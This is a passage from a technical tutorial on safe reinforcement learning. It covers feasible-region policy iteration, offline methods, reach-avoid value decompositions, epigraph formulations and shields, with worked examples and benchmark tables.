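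Suppose the car starts with a policy that coasts until it is 5 metres from the wall and then brakes at full force. When the car starts farther away than that, this policy is safe only at speeds up to about 4.5 metres per second. At 10 metres and 6 metres per second, the car needs 9 metres to stop but starts braking with only 5 left, so the policy's safety value is 4, although the state is feasible.

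In the first round, the algorithm finds that braking lowers the value of this state and of similar ones. The new policy therefore brakes immediately, slowing the car to 4.5 metres per second within 4 metres. The car then needs 5 metres to stop and has 6 left, so after one round the state is in the policy's feasible region.

If the car earns reward for speed, it can also speed up inside the old region, but at 10 metres from the wall it can reach only about 4.5 metres per second. In the next round the region is larger, and the limit at that distance rises to about 6.3 metres per second. A small feasible region therefore limits the reward the agent can earn.

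### Why the region grows and the value rises

The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, deterministic transitions and exact computation in every step. Let $R^\pi F$ be the right-hand side of the feasibility function's equation under policy $\pi$, and let $R^*F$ be the same expression with the safest next action instead of the one $\pi$ chooses. The proofs use the fact that increasing $F$ never decreases $R^\pi F$ or $R^*F$.

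Region growth follows from comparing the old policy $\pi$ with the new one, $\pi'$. If the agent takes one action from $\pi'$ and then returns to $\pi$, its feasibility function cannot get worse, because $\pi'$ picks the safest next action:

$$F^\pi = R^\pi F^\pi \ \ge\ R^* F^\pi = R^{\pi'} F^\pi$$

Applying $R^{\pi'}$ again extends this to two actions from $\pi'$, then three, and so on. In the limit the agent follows $\pi'$ forever, so $F^{\pi'} \le F^\pi$ in every state, and any state that is feasible under $\pi$ stays feasible under $\pi'$.

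The same argument works for reward inside the old region. The old policy never leaves its own region, so its action is always among those the new policy may choose. Taking one step with the new policy and then following the old one is therefore at least as good as following the old policy throughout. The new policy also stays in the region, so the argument can be repeated at each step, which gives $V^{\pi'} \ge V^\pi$ throughout $X^\pi$.

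For the speed of convergence, the proof also needs $R^*$ to bring any two functions closer together by a factor of $\gamma$. After $k$ rounds,

$$\|F^{\pi_k} - F^*\|_\infty \le \gamma^k\, \|F^{\pi_0} - F^*\|_\infty$$

where the norm is the largest difference over all states. For the constraint decay function, this has a simple meaning. In a feasible state $F^*$ is 0, so $\gamma^N \le \gamma^k$, and any violation the policy still causes from there must be at least $k$ steps away. A fixed policy with deterministic transitions either violates the constraint before it revisits a state or never does. The region is therefore complete after at most as many rounds as there are states.

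The theorem for reward is narrower. It bounds how far $V^{\pi_k}$ can fall short of the best value the agent could reach without leaving the region of the starting policy. If that region is tiny, the bound covers very little. But any later policy can serve as the starting point, and once the region is complete, the theorem gives convergence to the best safe policy. Yang and colleagues stress that the agent's reward value already improves while the region is growing.

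Their definition of a feasibility function is stricter than the tutorial's because it also requires a contraction. The cost value and the constraint decay function qualify. The safety value doesn't quite qualify, because its exact equation is not a contraction and its discounted version can misplace the boundary. The argument that the region grows still holds for the exact safety value, but the convergence rate does not.

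In the exact algorithm, as with the hard barrier, the reward part depends on the safety part but not the reverse, even though the agent learns both at once. Outside the feasible region, the update uses only the feasibility function, and inside it every permitted action is equally safe. The reward therefore has no effect on how the region grows, except through ties between equally safe actions.

### Results on small tasks

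Yang and colleagues first tested the method on four grid worlds, using one table for reward and one for cost. Their agent removed actions as soon as the cost table showed they were infeasible, and it quickly reached zero violations and the best return. A Lagrangian version had to raise its multiplier until the cost outweighed the reward, and it converged more slowly and oscillated strongly.

For continuous tasks, they combined the method with soft actor-critic (SAC), a deep reinforcement learning algorithm. One network estimates the constraint decay function for each state and action. Because the network rarely outputs exactly zero, the agent treats any value below 0.1 as feasible. With their discount factor of 0.99, this accepts any state whose first violation is at least 230 steps away. The threshold is sound only if an agent that can avoid violations for that long can avoid them forever.

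Inside the estimated region, the policy's objective includes a logarithmic penalty that grows without limit as the estimate approaches 0.1. The algorithm gradually reduces the penalty's weight during training, so the policy can move closer to the boundary.

The next table gives the share of test runs with a violation, followed by the return, for three of the five algorithms compared. A return of 0 matches a controller that plans ahead with a known model, and −1 matches random actions.

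| Task | Feasible Policy Iteration | SAC with a multiplier | Constrained policy optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 0%, −0.01 | 0%, −0.20 | 4%, 0.17 |
| Lane keeping | 0%, −0.25 | 0%, −0.22 | 100%, −17.56 |
| Pendulum | 0%, −0.10 | 0%, −0.59 | 0%, −0.04 |
| Quadrotor | 0%, −0.03 | 9%, −5.81 | 0%, −0.06 |

Feasible Policy Iteration was the only one of the five without a violation on any task, but on lane keeping and the pendulum it did not earn the most among the safe policies. Each result averages only three training runs, and the percentages suggest only about 15 to 24 starting states per task, so the tests could have missed a rare failure. Plots show the learned regions expanding towards the maximum during training. In the tutorial's braking task, the policy's region was close to the largest possible one after 10,000 iterations.

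### Learning from recorded data

Dividing the states by feasibility also suits offline learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded steps. FISOR (Zheng et al., 2024) estimates the safety value from such data. It maximises return in feasible states and minimises future violations in the others. Its policy imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones.

The main difficulty is the minimum over actions in the Bellman equation. The network's estimates for actions that never appear in the data are guesses, and taking the minimum selects the guesses that are too optimistic. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the remedy that its method, FOCAL, adopts from FISOR. The agent fits the safety value of a state to the values of its recorded actions,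 with a larger penalty for overestimates than for underestimates. The fitted value ends up close to that of the safest recorded action, and the agent does not have to evaluate any unrecorded ones.

FOCAL changes how the agent turns these estimates into a policy. FISOR weights each recorded action by the exponential of its estimated advantage over the average, so a few overestimated actions can dominate the update. Keswani and colleagues prove that the variance of such an update depends exponentially on the error in the advantage. In FOCAL, the policy instead follows the slope of one of the two critics. It moves towards higher reward if the recorded state and action both look feasible, and towards a lower safety value if neither does. If only one does, the agent skips the step. Another term keeps the policy close to the recorded action.

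After training, FOCAL samples actions more narrowly the closer the safety value is to zero. It then uses the critics to filter the candidates.

Both methods build $h$ from a recorded cost, as −1 for a harmless step and 25 for a violation. With only two values, much of the advantage of a graded measure is lost. For deterministic transitions and a first violation $N$ steps away, the discounted equation gives

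$$F = 26\,\gamma^N - 1$$

which is the constraint decay function on a different scale. It measures how soon a violation will come, but not how close the agent is to an obstacle that it can still avoid. The formula also shows why the larger number helps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation has to be at least 325 steps away before the state looks feasible. If $h$ were 1 for a violation, 69 steps would be enough.

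### Random and unknown dynamics

When transitions are deterministic, each policy has a single worst moment. When they are random, one option is to plan for the worst outcome. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a game in which the agent chooses actions to stay safe and an opponent chooses disturbances to prevent it. If the car's brakes deliver between 1.5 and 2 metres per second squared, depending on the road, the agent has to plan for 1.5. The car then needs 12 metres to stop from 6 metres per second, so the state 10 metres from the wall is infeasible, even if poor grip is rare.

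In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) measure safety by the probability of never violating the constraint. Their agents face a new task without knowing exactly which one it is, so the state includes the agent's beliefs about the task. Suppose the car can brake at 2 metres per second squared on a dry road and 1.5 on a wet one, and believes the road is dry with probability 0.9 and wet otherwise. At 10 metres and 6 metres per second, it can stay safe with probability 0.9. If it has already tested the brakes and knows that the road is dry, the probability is 1 at the same position and speed.

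This probability also needs a discount to give a contraction. The discounted value is exactly the probability that no violation happens before an episode of random length ends. It is never lower than the probability of staying safe forever, so any error is again optimistic. In the example, the discounted value is about 0.92 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and steps of a tenth of a second, because the episode sometimes ends before the car on the wet road reaches the wall.

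*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures safety by whether the agent can reach a base set of states without a violation. The discounted value is an expectation that gives early arrivals more weight than late ones. For a fixed policy, discounting doesn't change which states have a positive value, but a positive value shows only that a safe arrival is possible, not that it is certain.

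### When both estimates keep moving

The main objection to joint learning is that the estimates can destabilise each other. An error in the estimated feasible region gives the policy the wrong objective in some states. The policy then changes and visits other states, so both critics must adapt to it while it keeps adapting to them. Keswani and colleagues give this instability as their reason for training the critics separately from the policy.

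In the exact version of Feasible Policy Iteration this cannot happen, because the region never shrinks and does not depend on the reward. Neural networks weaken that protection because the same weights determine the actions inside and outside the region, so an update that raises reward in one place can make the policy less safe in another. The log penalty discourages such updates but relies on an estimated boundary.

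Training the critics before the policy prevents the policy from influencing them. This works for offline data because the critics estimate what the best recorded actions can achieve rather than what the current policy achieves. An agent that gathers its own data cannot separate critic training from policy training so easily, because its policy determines which states it learns about.

Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, argue that this makes safe policies hard to improve further. The safer the policy, the fewer violations appear in its data, and the less the agent can learn about where the boundary is. They analyse the constraint decay function when the agent estimates it from $K$ independent runs. If the number of steps to the first violation has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected relative error is at most

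$$\frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma}{\sqrt{K}} + \frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\,\sigma^2}{\gamma^{\mu}}$$

They also prove, under several assumptions, that a safer policy has a larger $\sigma$ in states that are far from a violation but still lead to one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, doubling the mean from 100 to 200 steps and the standard deviation from 50 to 100 raises the second term from about 0.7 to 7.5. This is only an upper limit on the error, so the guarantee weakens as it grows, but the actual error need not increase.

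Forgetting adds to the problem, because a network that no longer sees violations can lose what it learned from earlier ones, whereas a hard barrier keeps every mark it has made. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists such forgetting and the large number of samples needed among the obstacles to guaranteeing safety with learned reachability functions.

Yang and colleagues respond by training a second policy that tries to violate the constraint. Once more than 95% of the states in the data are feasible, this policy collects half of the samples. The agent reweights these samples by how likely the main policy would have been to produce them. Each weight is a product over many steps and can shrink to nearly zero, so the method also keeps the two policies similar. The second policy adds real constraint violations during training, so the approach is better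 suited to simulators than to learning on a physical car.

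## Splitting one value into several reach and avoid problems

The safety value depends only on the worst moment of a run, whereas reward in the methods so far is a sum over the whole run. Some tasks need only one good moment. A delivery robot, for example, has to reach its destination only once. For such a task, the reward part can be the reward at the best moment of the run, and it can be combined with the safety part by taking the minimum of the two.

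Let the target function $g(x)$ be zero or more inside the target and negative outside, such as the target's radius minus the distance to its centre. The safety margin $-h(x)$ is zero or more where the constraint holds. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on an objective of this kind, which requires them to reach the target without violating the constraint beforehand. In a task with a moving point, agents that minimised an ordinary sum of costs did worse, which the paper attributes to the sum being only a proxy for the desired property. But the reach-avoid objective ignores everything after arrival, so a car may reach the target too fast to stop.

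### Reaching a target and staying safe afterwards

Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, extend the safety requirement to the whole run. The value of their reach-always-avoid problem is

$$V^*_{\text{RAA}}(x_0) = \max_{a_0,a_1,\dots} \min\left\{\max_t g(x_t),\ \min_t -h(x_t)\right\}$$

It is zero or more exactly when some sequence of actions reaches the target and never violates the constraint.

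The minimum of two separately optimised values gives only an upper bound. If $V^*_R$ is the highest value of $g$ the agent can reach when it ignores safety, then

$$V^*_{\text{RAA}}(x) \le \min\left\{V^*_R(x),\ -F^*(x)\right\}$$

As with adding separately optimised values, there may be no single policy that attains both.

The exact decomposition solves the two problems in order. The agent first computes the safety value $F^*$, then uses it to change the target:

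$$\tilde g(x) = \min\{g(x),\ -F^*(x)\}$$

A state now counts as a target only if the agent can stay safe from there for ever. Sharpless and colleagues prove that an ordinary reach-avoid problem with this target has the right value:

$$V^*_{\text{RAA}}(x_0) = \max_{a_0,a_1,\dots} \max_t \min\left\{\tilde g(x_t),\ \min_{\tau \le t} -h(x_\tau)\right\}$$

The proof cuts a run at time $t$. The last term covers safety up to the cut, and $-F^*(x_t)$ is the best margin available after it. Because transitions are deterministic, the agent can follow any actions to $x_t$ and then switch to the safest actions from there, so one run achieves both parts. The corresponding Bellman equation is

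$$V(x) = \min\left\{\max\left\{\tilde g(x),\ \max_a V(x')\right\},\ -h(x)\right\}$$

As with the safety value, learning uses a discounted version that approaches the exact value as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

A grid of nine cells is small enough to solve by hand. The robot starts in the bottom row and moves up one row at each step, either straight or diagonally. Once in the top row, it stays where it is.

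| Row | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Danger | Danger | Free |
| Second | Large target | Free | Small target |
| Bottom | Start | Start | Start |

The target function is 3 at the large target, 1 at the small one and −1 elsewhere. The safety margin is −1 in the dangerous cells and 2 elsewhere. The calculation has three steps:

1. The robot computes the best future margin, $-F^*$. From the large target it can move only into danger, so the value there is −1. In every other cell of the lower two rows it is 2.
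2. It changes the targets. The large one drops to min{3, −1} = −1 and the small one stays at min{1, 2} = 1.
3. It solves the reach-avoid problem with the new targets. The small target is within reach of the centre and right starts, which get a value of 1. The left start gets −1.

| Start | Best target value | Best safety margin | Minimum of the two | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
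| Centre | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Right | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

From the left start, the robot can take the large target or reach the free cell at the top, but not both. The minimum is positive anyway. From the centre, the task is possible, but the minimum still overstates the value because it counts a target that leads to certain collision.

Sharpless and colleagues found the same contrast in a grid of 80 by 120 cells. Agents with the older reach-avoid objective reached the target but sometimes ended up where a later collision was inevitable. Agents with the new objective chose positions from which they could stay safe.

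### Reaching two targets in either order

The reach-reach problem replaces the safety part with another target. Its value is the highest achievable minimum of $\max_t g_1(x_t)$ and $\max_t g_2(x_t)$. The agent first solves two separate reach problems, whose values are $V_1^*$ and $V_2^*$, and then a third reach problem with the target function

$$\tilde g(x) = \max\left\{\min\{g_1(x), V_2^*(x)\},\ \min\{g_2(x), V_1^*(x)\}\right\}$$

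By the theorem, the highest value of $\tilde g$ the agent can reach equals the reach-reach value. In other words, the agent looks for a state in one target from which it can still reach the other.

In the paper's example, a boat has to supply two islands downstream, one to the west and one to the east. It can reach either, but the current is too strong to cross between them. At the start, both separate values are positive, so their minimum is too. At the western island, $V_2^*$ is negative, which makes $\tilde g$ negative, and $\tilde g$ is also negative at the eastern island. The third problem therefore correctly shows that the boat can't supply both.

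Computing these values requires no memory, but acting on them can require it, as keeping to a damage budget does. For example, a robot that must reach targets at both ends of a corridor has to turn left the first time it is at the midpoint and right the next time. Sharpless and colleagues therefore add two numbers to the state, the best value so far for each target. In the reach-always-avoid problem, the two numbers are the best target value and the worst safety margin so far. Sharpless and colleagues prove that remembering more of the past than these numbers cannot improve the optimal value.

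### Learning the parts together

For larger tasks, Sharpless and colleagues developed DOHJ-PPO, a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update changes the policy. The theorems assume the agent already has the component values, but DOHJ-PPO trains a separate policy and critic for each component and for the combined problem, all at the same time, and builds $\tilde g$ from the current estimates.

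This can fail if the component policies learn about states that are irrelevant to the combined task. For example, a policy that only avoids danger may settle in a safe corner far from the target, so its critic learns little about safety near the target. DOHJ-PPO therefore starts the component runs from states that the combined policy has visited. Without this step, DOHJ-PPO did no better than standard baselines such as constrained PPO.

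The tests covered both problems in four simulated environments, including a one-legged hopping robot and an F-16 with 26 observed variables. In one task, the aircraft had to fly through a target area and then avoid the wall behind it. Across 1,000 runs per task, DOHJ-PPO had the highest or second-highest success rate in every task. The ten baselines included Lagrangian methods, earlier reachability methods and methods based on temporal logic. Most often achieved one objective, but few achieved both in the harder environments.

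Some baselines were designed for sums of reward and cost, so the experimenters gave them a substitute for the actual task. For the two-target task, they tried three versions of constrained PPO. The version that replaced the minimum with a sum in both the reward and the constraint did far better than the others, although it was the furthest from the stated goal. A baseline's weak result may therefore be partly due to how the task was reformulated.

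A further test added random noise to the velocities of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. On the reach-always-avoid task, with noise up to a moderate level, DOHJ-PPO's best success rate was 8% to 22% higher than the next-best method's. At the highest noise level, all methods did equally badly. On the two-target task, DOHJ-PPO's lead was above 30% at every noise level except the moderate one, where it was above 15%. These figures use each method's best result from three training runs, so they don't show how much the runs varied.

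### From a task formula to a graph of values

Real tasks often combine more than two requirements. *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control* (Sharpless, So et al., 2026) extends the approach to temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually", "until" and "next". Each run gets a score on a formula, and the score is zero or more if the run satisfies the formula. "And" takes the minimum of two scores and "or" takes the maximum, while "always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" takes the maximum over time. The value of a formula is the highest score any sequence of actions can achieve.

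In four cases, part of a formula can be replaced with its own optimal value:

- The right-hand side of an "until".
- Either side of an "or".
- The formula that follows a "next".
- One side of an "and", if the agent's actions cannot change that side's score.

"Eventually stay in the depot for ever" is an example of the first case, since "eventually" is a special case of "until". The agent first solves for the states from which it can stay in the depot for ever, then uses those states as the target of a reach problem.

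An "and" between two parts that both depend on the actions does not split this way, which is why the boat's two values are misleading, so the formula must be rewritten first. To visit $N$ targets in any order, the agent must reach one of them in a state from which it can still complete the rest of the task, and satisfy the constraints until then. Applying this rule repeatedly to the rest of the task gives a graph in which each node is a reach-avoid problem and its children are the shorter tasks it depends on.

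For two targets and a wall to avoid, the graph has four nodes. The agent first solves the problem of avoiding the wall, then each target on its own, then both together. With $N$ targets there are $2^N$ nodes, so ten targets require 1,024. If the order of the targets is fixed, the graph is just a chain whose length grows linearly with $N$.

The method also covers tasks that never end, such as visiting several targets again and again. The value of such a task appears in its own definition, because reaching a target counts only if the agent can continue the cycle afterwards. Sharpless and colleagues therefore introduce a new Bellman equation for a loop of values. With a shared safety margin, it is

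$$V_i = (1-\gamma)\min\{g_i,-h\} + \gamma\min\left\{\max\left\{\min\{g_i, V_{i+1}^+\},\ V_i^+\right\},\ -h\right\}$$

where $V^+$ is the best value in the next state and the last target leads back to the first. The inner maximum gives the agent two options. It can count target $i$ as reached and move on to target $i+1$, or it can keep pursuing target $i$. The equation is a contraction and gives the correct value as $\gamma$ approaches 1, although for smaller $\gamma$ it favours short loops.

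The program valtr turns the formula into a graph. The learner, VDPPO, then trains one network for all the values and another for all the policies, with an extra input that identifies the node. It gathers runs for every node and updates each estimate with that node's Bellman equation, using the current estimates for the node's children. During the task, the agent starts at the top of the graph and moves to a child each time it completes a step. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) studies when the agent should switch nodes and constructs optimal policies that depend on the history of states.

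In simulation, VDPPO outperformed four baselines as the number of targets grew. The baselines included PPO with the formula's score as its reward, and LCRL, which adds to the state an automaton that tracks progress. When the targets had a fixed order, VDPPO reliably visited up to 128 of them. It also had the highest success rate in three harder tasks with 18 to 39 dimensions, in which agents herded other robots, delivered packages or used a robotic arm. The experimenters trained each learning method three times and tested it from 256 starting states.

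Sharpless and colleagues also ran two of these tasks on real robots. In one, a small drone and a four-legged robot had to herd three other drones through a narrow gap. The drone learned to fly through the gap and collect the herd, while the slower robot waited on the other side and then blocked the herd from spreading out. In the other, two drones made repeated deliveries and returned to the four-legged robot for supplies, without crashing. These demonstrations show that the policies can work outside a simulator, but they cannot establish that failures are rare.

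The scores can also lead an agent that has already reached its target to move far away, because this increases its safety margin and a larger margin can raise the minimum. Sharpless and colleagues avoided this in most of their tests by using scores that indicate only whether a condition holds.

### Making the required return an input

A formula can require the robot to arrive, but VDPPO has no way to minimise the energy it uses on the way, since energy adds up over the run. The epigraph form combines an ordinary return with a safety requirement that holds at every step. It adds a number $z$ to the state, the return that the agent still has to earn:

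$$\hat V(x_t,z_t) = \max_\pi \min\left\{\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r(x_{t+k}) - z_t,\ \min_{k\ge 0} -\gamma^k h(x_{t+k})\right\}$$

This value is non-negative exactly when some policy earns at least $z_t$ and stays safe forever. The largest $z$ with a non-negative value is therefore the best safe return. Discounting $h$ doesn't affect the answer, because it never changes the sign.

Suppose a robot can choose between three routes with fixed returns of 6, 8 and 10 and fixed worst safety margins of 1, 0.5 and −1. If it must earn 7, the routes score −1, 0.5 and −1, so the second route meets the requirement safely. If it must earn 9, they score −3, −1 and −1, so no route does. The highest requirement with a non-negative score is 8, the return of the best safe route.

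Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026), in *EpiFlow*, trace this rewriting to work on optimal control by Altarovici and colleagues (2013). They credit So and Fan's *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) with a Bellman recursion for agents that gather their own data. EpiFlow extends it to recorded data. After each step, the requirement changes to

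$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - r(x_t)}{\gamma}$$

which is the budget update from *Sauté RL* with reward in place of cost. The value then obeys

$$\hat V(x_t,z_t) = \min\left\{-h(x_t),\ \gamma\max_a \hat V(x_{t+1},z_{t+1})\right\}$$

Training on this recursion can fail because the required return $z$ appears only inside the next value. Let $V_s(x)$ be the best discounted safety margin when the agent ignores reward. $V_s$ satisfies the same recursion, so a network can fit the equation perfectly while ignoring $z$. Tayal and colleagues observed this collapse in their boat task, where the learned value hardly changed with $z$.

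Their remedy is a bound from two separate estimates:

$$\hat V(x,z) \le \min\{V_r(x)-z,\ V_s(x)\}$$

Here $V_r$ is the best return when the agent ignores safety. In the example with three routes, the bound for a requirement of 9 is min{10 − 9, 1} = 1, although the exact value is −1. The bound is therefore too loose to replace the recursion, but it falls as $z$ rises. EpiFlow uses the separate values only to correct the joint one, by penalising the network when its output exceeds the bound.

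After training, EpiFlow searches for the highest $z$ that looks feasible in each state. Its policy then maximises the learned value at that $z$ while staying close to the recorded actions. Over an infinite horizon, the discounted margin of any safe policy shrinks towards zero, so the exact $\hat V$ is never positive, and it is 0 for every $z$ below the best safe return. If the network overestimates $\hat V$ even slightly, the search can therefore select a $z$ that no safe policy can achieve. Tayal and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to such errors where the data near the boundary are sparse.

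The table gives normalised return followed by normalised cost, averaged over 500 test runs for each of five training runs. FISOR is the offline method from the previous section that divides states by feasibility, and BCQ-Lag is an offline Lagrangian method.

| Task | EpiFlow | FISOR | BCQ-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 0.82, 0.00 | 0.73, 0.86 | 0.65, 1.89 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.93, 0.00 | 0.77, 0.00 | 1.06, 58.50 |
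| Ant | 0.81, 0.00 | 0.65, 0.00 | 1.00, 7.40 |
| Hopper | 0.15, 0.05 | 0.02, 0.16 | 0.72, 19.80 |
| Walker2D | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.09, 0.25 | 0.78, 3.50 |

EpiFlow had higher returns than FISOR on all five tasks, at equal or lower cost. But its returns on Hopper and Walker2D were very low, so it stayed nearly safe on those two mostly by making little progress on the task. The benchmark counts any cost below 1 as safe, which corresponds to fewer than ten violations per run. EpiFlow's cost of 0.10 on Walker2D is about one violation per run, although its problem formulation allows none.

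### Where the proofs need deterministic transitions

The reach-always-avoid and reach-reach theorems, the decomposition of temporal-logic formulas and EpiFlow's recursion all assume deterministic transitions. With random transitions, the order of averaging and taking a minimum matters. Suppose half of all runs score 1 for reaching the target but have a safety margin of −1, and the other half score −1 for missing it but have a margin of 1. The minimum of the two averages is 0, but the average of each run's minimum is −1. Sharpless and colleagues note that their equalities become inequalities under an expectation.

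DOHJ-PPO swaps the two operations anyway. Sharpless and colleagues prove that the swap never overestimates the optimal discounted value when the policy is random and the environment is deterministic. For random transitions, they have no such guarantee and rely on the noise test as evidence. EpiFlow also lacks the data to plan for the worst outcome, which would require knowing every state that can follow an action. Its dataset contains only one next state for each step.

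One alternative is to measure the probability of success. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) rewrites the probability of reaching a target within a fixed time, without first entering a forbidden set, as an exact sum of rewards. A simple version gives a reward of 1 on arrival and ends the run at arrival or failure, so the expected total equals the probability of success. The agent can then use an ordinary Bellman equation even though transitions are random, but the value no longer measures the width of the safety margin.

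## Shields and safety filters: safety kept outside the learner

A designer can also leave the reward learner unchanged and add a separate component that checks every action before the agent takes it. Computer scientists usually call this component a shield, and control engineers call it a safety filter. The learner then needs only an ordinary value function for reward.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) argue that simple methods may be enough to enforce safety even when the learning algorithm is complex. Their shield depends on the safety rule, a simplified model of the environment and the agent's observed behaviour, but not on how the agent learns, so the designer can replace the learning algorithm and keep the shield. The shield also protects the agent from the first training step, whereas a Lagrangian method raises its multiplier only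 after violations occur.

### From a rule and a model to a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues write safety rules in temporal logic and compute the shield automatically. For rules that forbid something from ever happening, the computation has three steps:

1. A program translates the rule into an automaton, a small machine that follows the run and enters an error state as soon as the agent breaks the rule.
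2. It combines the automaton with a model that lists the states each action can lead to. A combined state records both the agent's situation and whatever the rule needs to remember about the past.
3. It deletes every action that could lead to an error state. It then deletes every action that could lead to a state with no actions left, and repeats this until nothing changes.

The memory in the second step allows rules such as "never enter the passage without sounding the horn first", though the rule "never do damage" needs no memory. For the warehouse robot, the first deletion removes "fast" and "slow", and the next removes "short", leaving only "long".

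A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of permitted actions, or afterwards, by checking the agent's proposed action and replacing it with a safe one if necessary. Permitted actions are easy to list when there are only a few possible actions, but not when the action is continuous, such as a steering angle, so filters for continuous actions usually act afterwards.

In Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones in every scenario, and most of them learned better. They say the main drawback is that someone has to supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe.

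### Thresholds for risk

If every action carries some risk, a shield that rules out all damage leaves the agent with nothing to do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) instead uses probabilistic model checking, which calculates the probability of events in an MDP with known transition probabilities. If runs end at the first damage, the lowest achievable probability of damage after an action obeys

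$$q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[d + \min_{a'} q^*(s',a')\right]$$

This equation contains no reward. A probabilistic shield can permit every action whose value is at or below a threshold, and the reward learner then chooses among those actions.

| Threshold | Permitted at the start | Permitted in the passage | Return | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Long | None | 6 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Long, short | Slow | 8 | 0.02 |
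| 0.1 | Long, short | Slow, fast | 10 | 0.1 |

A shield with a threshold of 0.05 checks each action separately, so the robot can never mix "fast" with "slow". The robot therefore earns less than the 8.75 it could earn under a limit of 0.05 on expected damage.

Judging each action separately can also permit too much risk. Suppose the robot makes ten deliveries in one run, and the run ends if it does damage. At each delivery, the lowest risk after "slow" is 0.02, because the robot could take the long route for all the remaining deliveries. The shield therefore permits "slow" every time, and a robot that always chooses it has a damage probability of $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 0.18. To keep the risk for the whole run within 0.05 without randomizing, the robot could choose "slow" on at most two deliveries. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies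 shields that provide probabilistic safety guarantees.

A fixed threshold can also leave the agent without any permitted action. For example, a threshold of 0.01 rules out both "slow" and "fast" for a robot that starts in the passage. A relative threshold avoids this by permitting every action whose risk is at most some multiple of the lowest available risk. With a multiple of 2, the robot is allowed to choose "slow" in the passage. At the start it has to choose "long", because the risk of "long" is zero and twice zero is zero.

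*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) adjusts the probabilities of actions according to their risk instead of dividing actions into permitted and forbidden. Its shield uses noisy sensor readings to make the agent's policy safer. It can do this by multiplying each action's probability by its chance of being safe and rescaling the results. If the robot is equally likely to choose "fast" and "slow" in the passage, this lowers the probability of "fast" only from 0.5 to about 0.48, because both actions are usually harmless. Gradual reweighting therefore works best when the actions differ greatly in risk.

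All these calculations depend on the model's probabilities. If the damage probability of "slow" is between 0.01 and 0.06, a shield with a threshold of 0.05 must forbid "slow" to be certain of staying within the limit. More data can narrow the range and allow the shield to permit more. Recent work extends shields to models that the agent learns, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and to offline learning, as in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026).

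### The hard barrier is the most permissive shield

For a threshold of zero, the shield and the optimal hard barrier function $B^*$ describe the same set of actions. A shield is correct if every agent that follows it avoids damage with probability one and always has a permitted action. By the definition of $B^*$, the actions with $B^* = 0$ form a correct shield.

The optimal barrier $B^*$ is the most permissive shield for almost-sure safety. If a correct shield permits an action, the agent can take that action and then follow permitted actions forever without damage. This is the condition for $B^* = 0$, so the barrier permits the action too.

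The two computations match as well. Each round of deletions from the model is the barrier's update applied to every possible transition at once.

A shield computed from a correct model is complete before the robot moves, so the robot does no damage. The barrier learner needs no model, but it has to observe damage from "fast" and "slow" before it forbids them. However, if engineers estimate the shield's model by driving other robots through the passage, those robots do the damage instead.

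The shield also depends on its model being correct. If the model omits the chance that "slow" causes damage, the shield permits "slow" indefinitely, while the barrier learner forbids it after the first accident. If the model includes a collision that cannot happen, the shield may permanently forbid a safe action, which the barrier learner never does.

He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, develop a graded counterpart for continuous, deterministic systems. Their function $Q^B(x,a)$ is zero or less for permitted actions, and the agent takes the permitted action with the best performance value. They learn $Q^B$ from recorded transitions, with the safety value's Bellman equation in state-action form:

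$$Q^B(x,a) = \max\left\{h(x),\ \min_{a'} Q^B(x',a')\right\}$$

Because the action is an input, the filter can judge it without a model that predicts the next state.

As with the state version, the equation has several solutions, and the smallest one gives the largest possible safe region. He and colleagues prove that any other solution that permits at least one action is also a valid filter, though its region may be smaller. They add a term to the training loss that pushes the values down towards the smallest solution, but if this term has too much weight, it can push the values below that solution, and the filter may then permit unsafe actions.

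### Safety critics and a second policy

A safety critic estimates the probability of future failure from experience, giving the agent a learned version of a probabilistic shield. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) describes SQRL (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) as training such a critic first, then using it to constrain the policy while the agent learns new tasks. Recovery RL (Thananjeyan and colleagues, 2021) adds a second policy for recovery, so that one policy can focus on the task and the other on safety.

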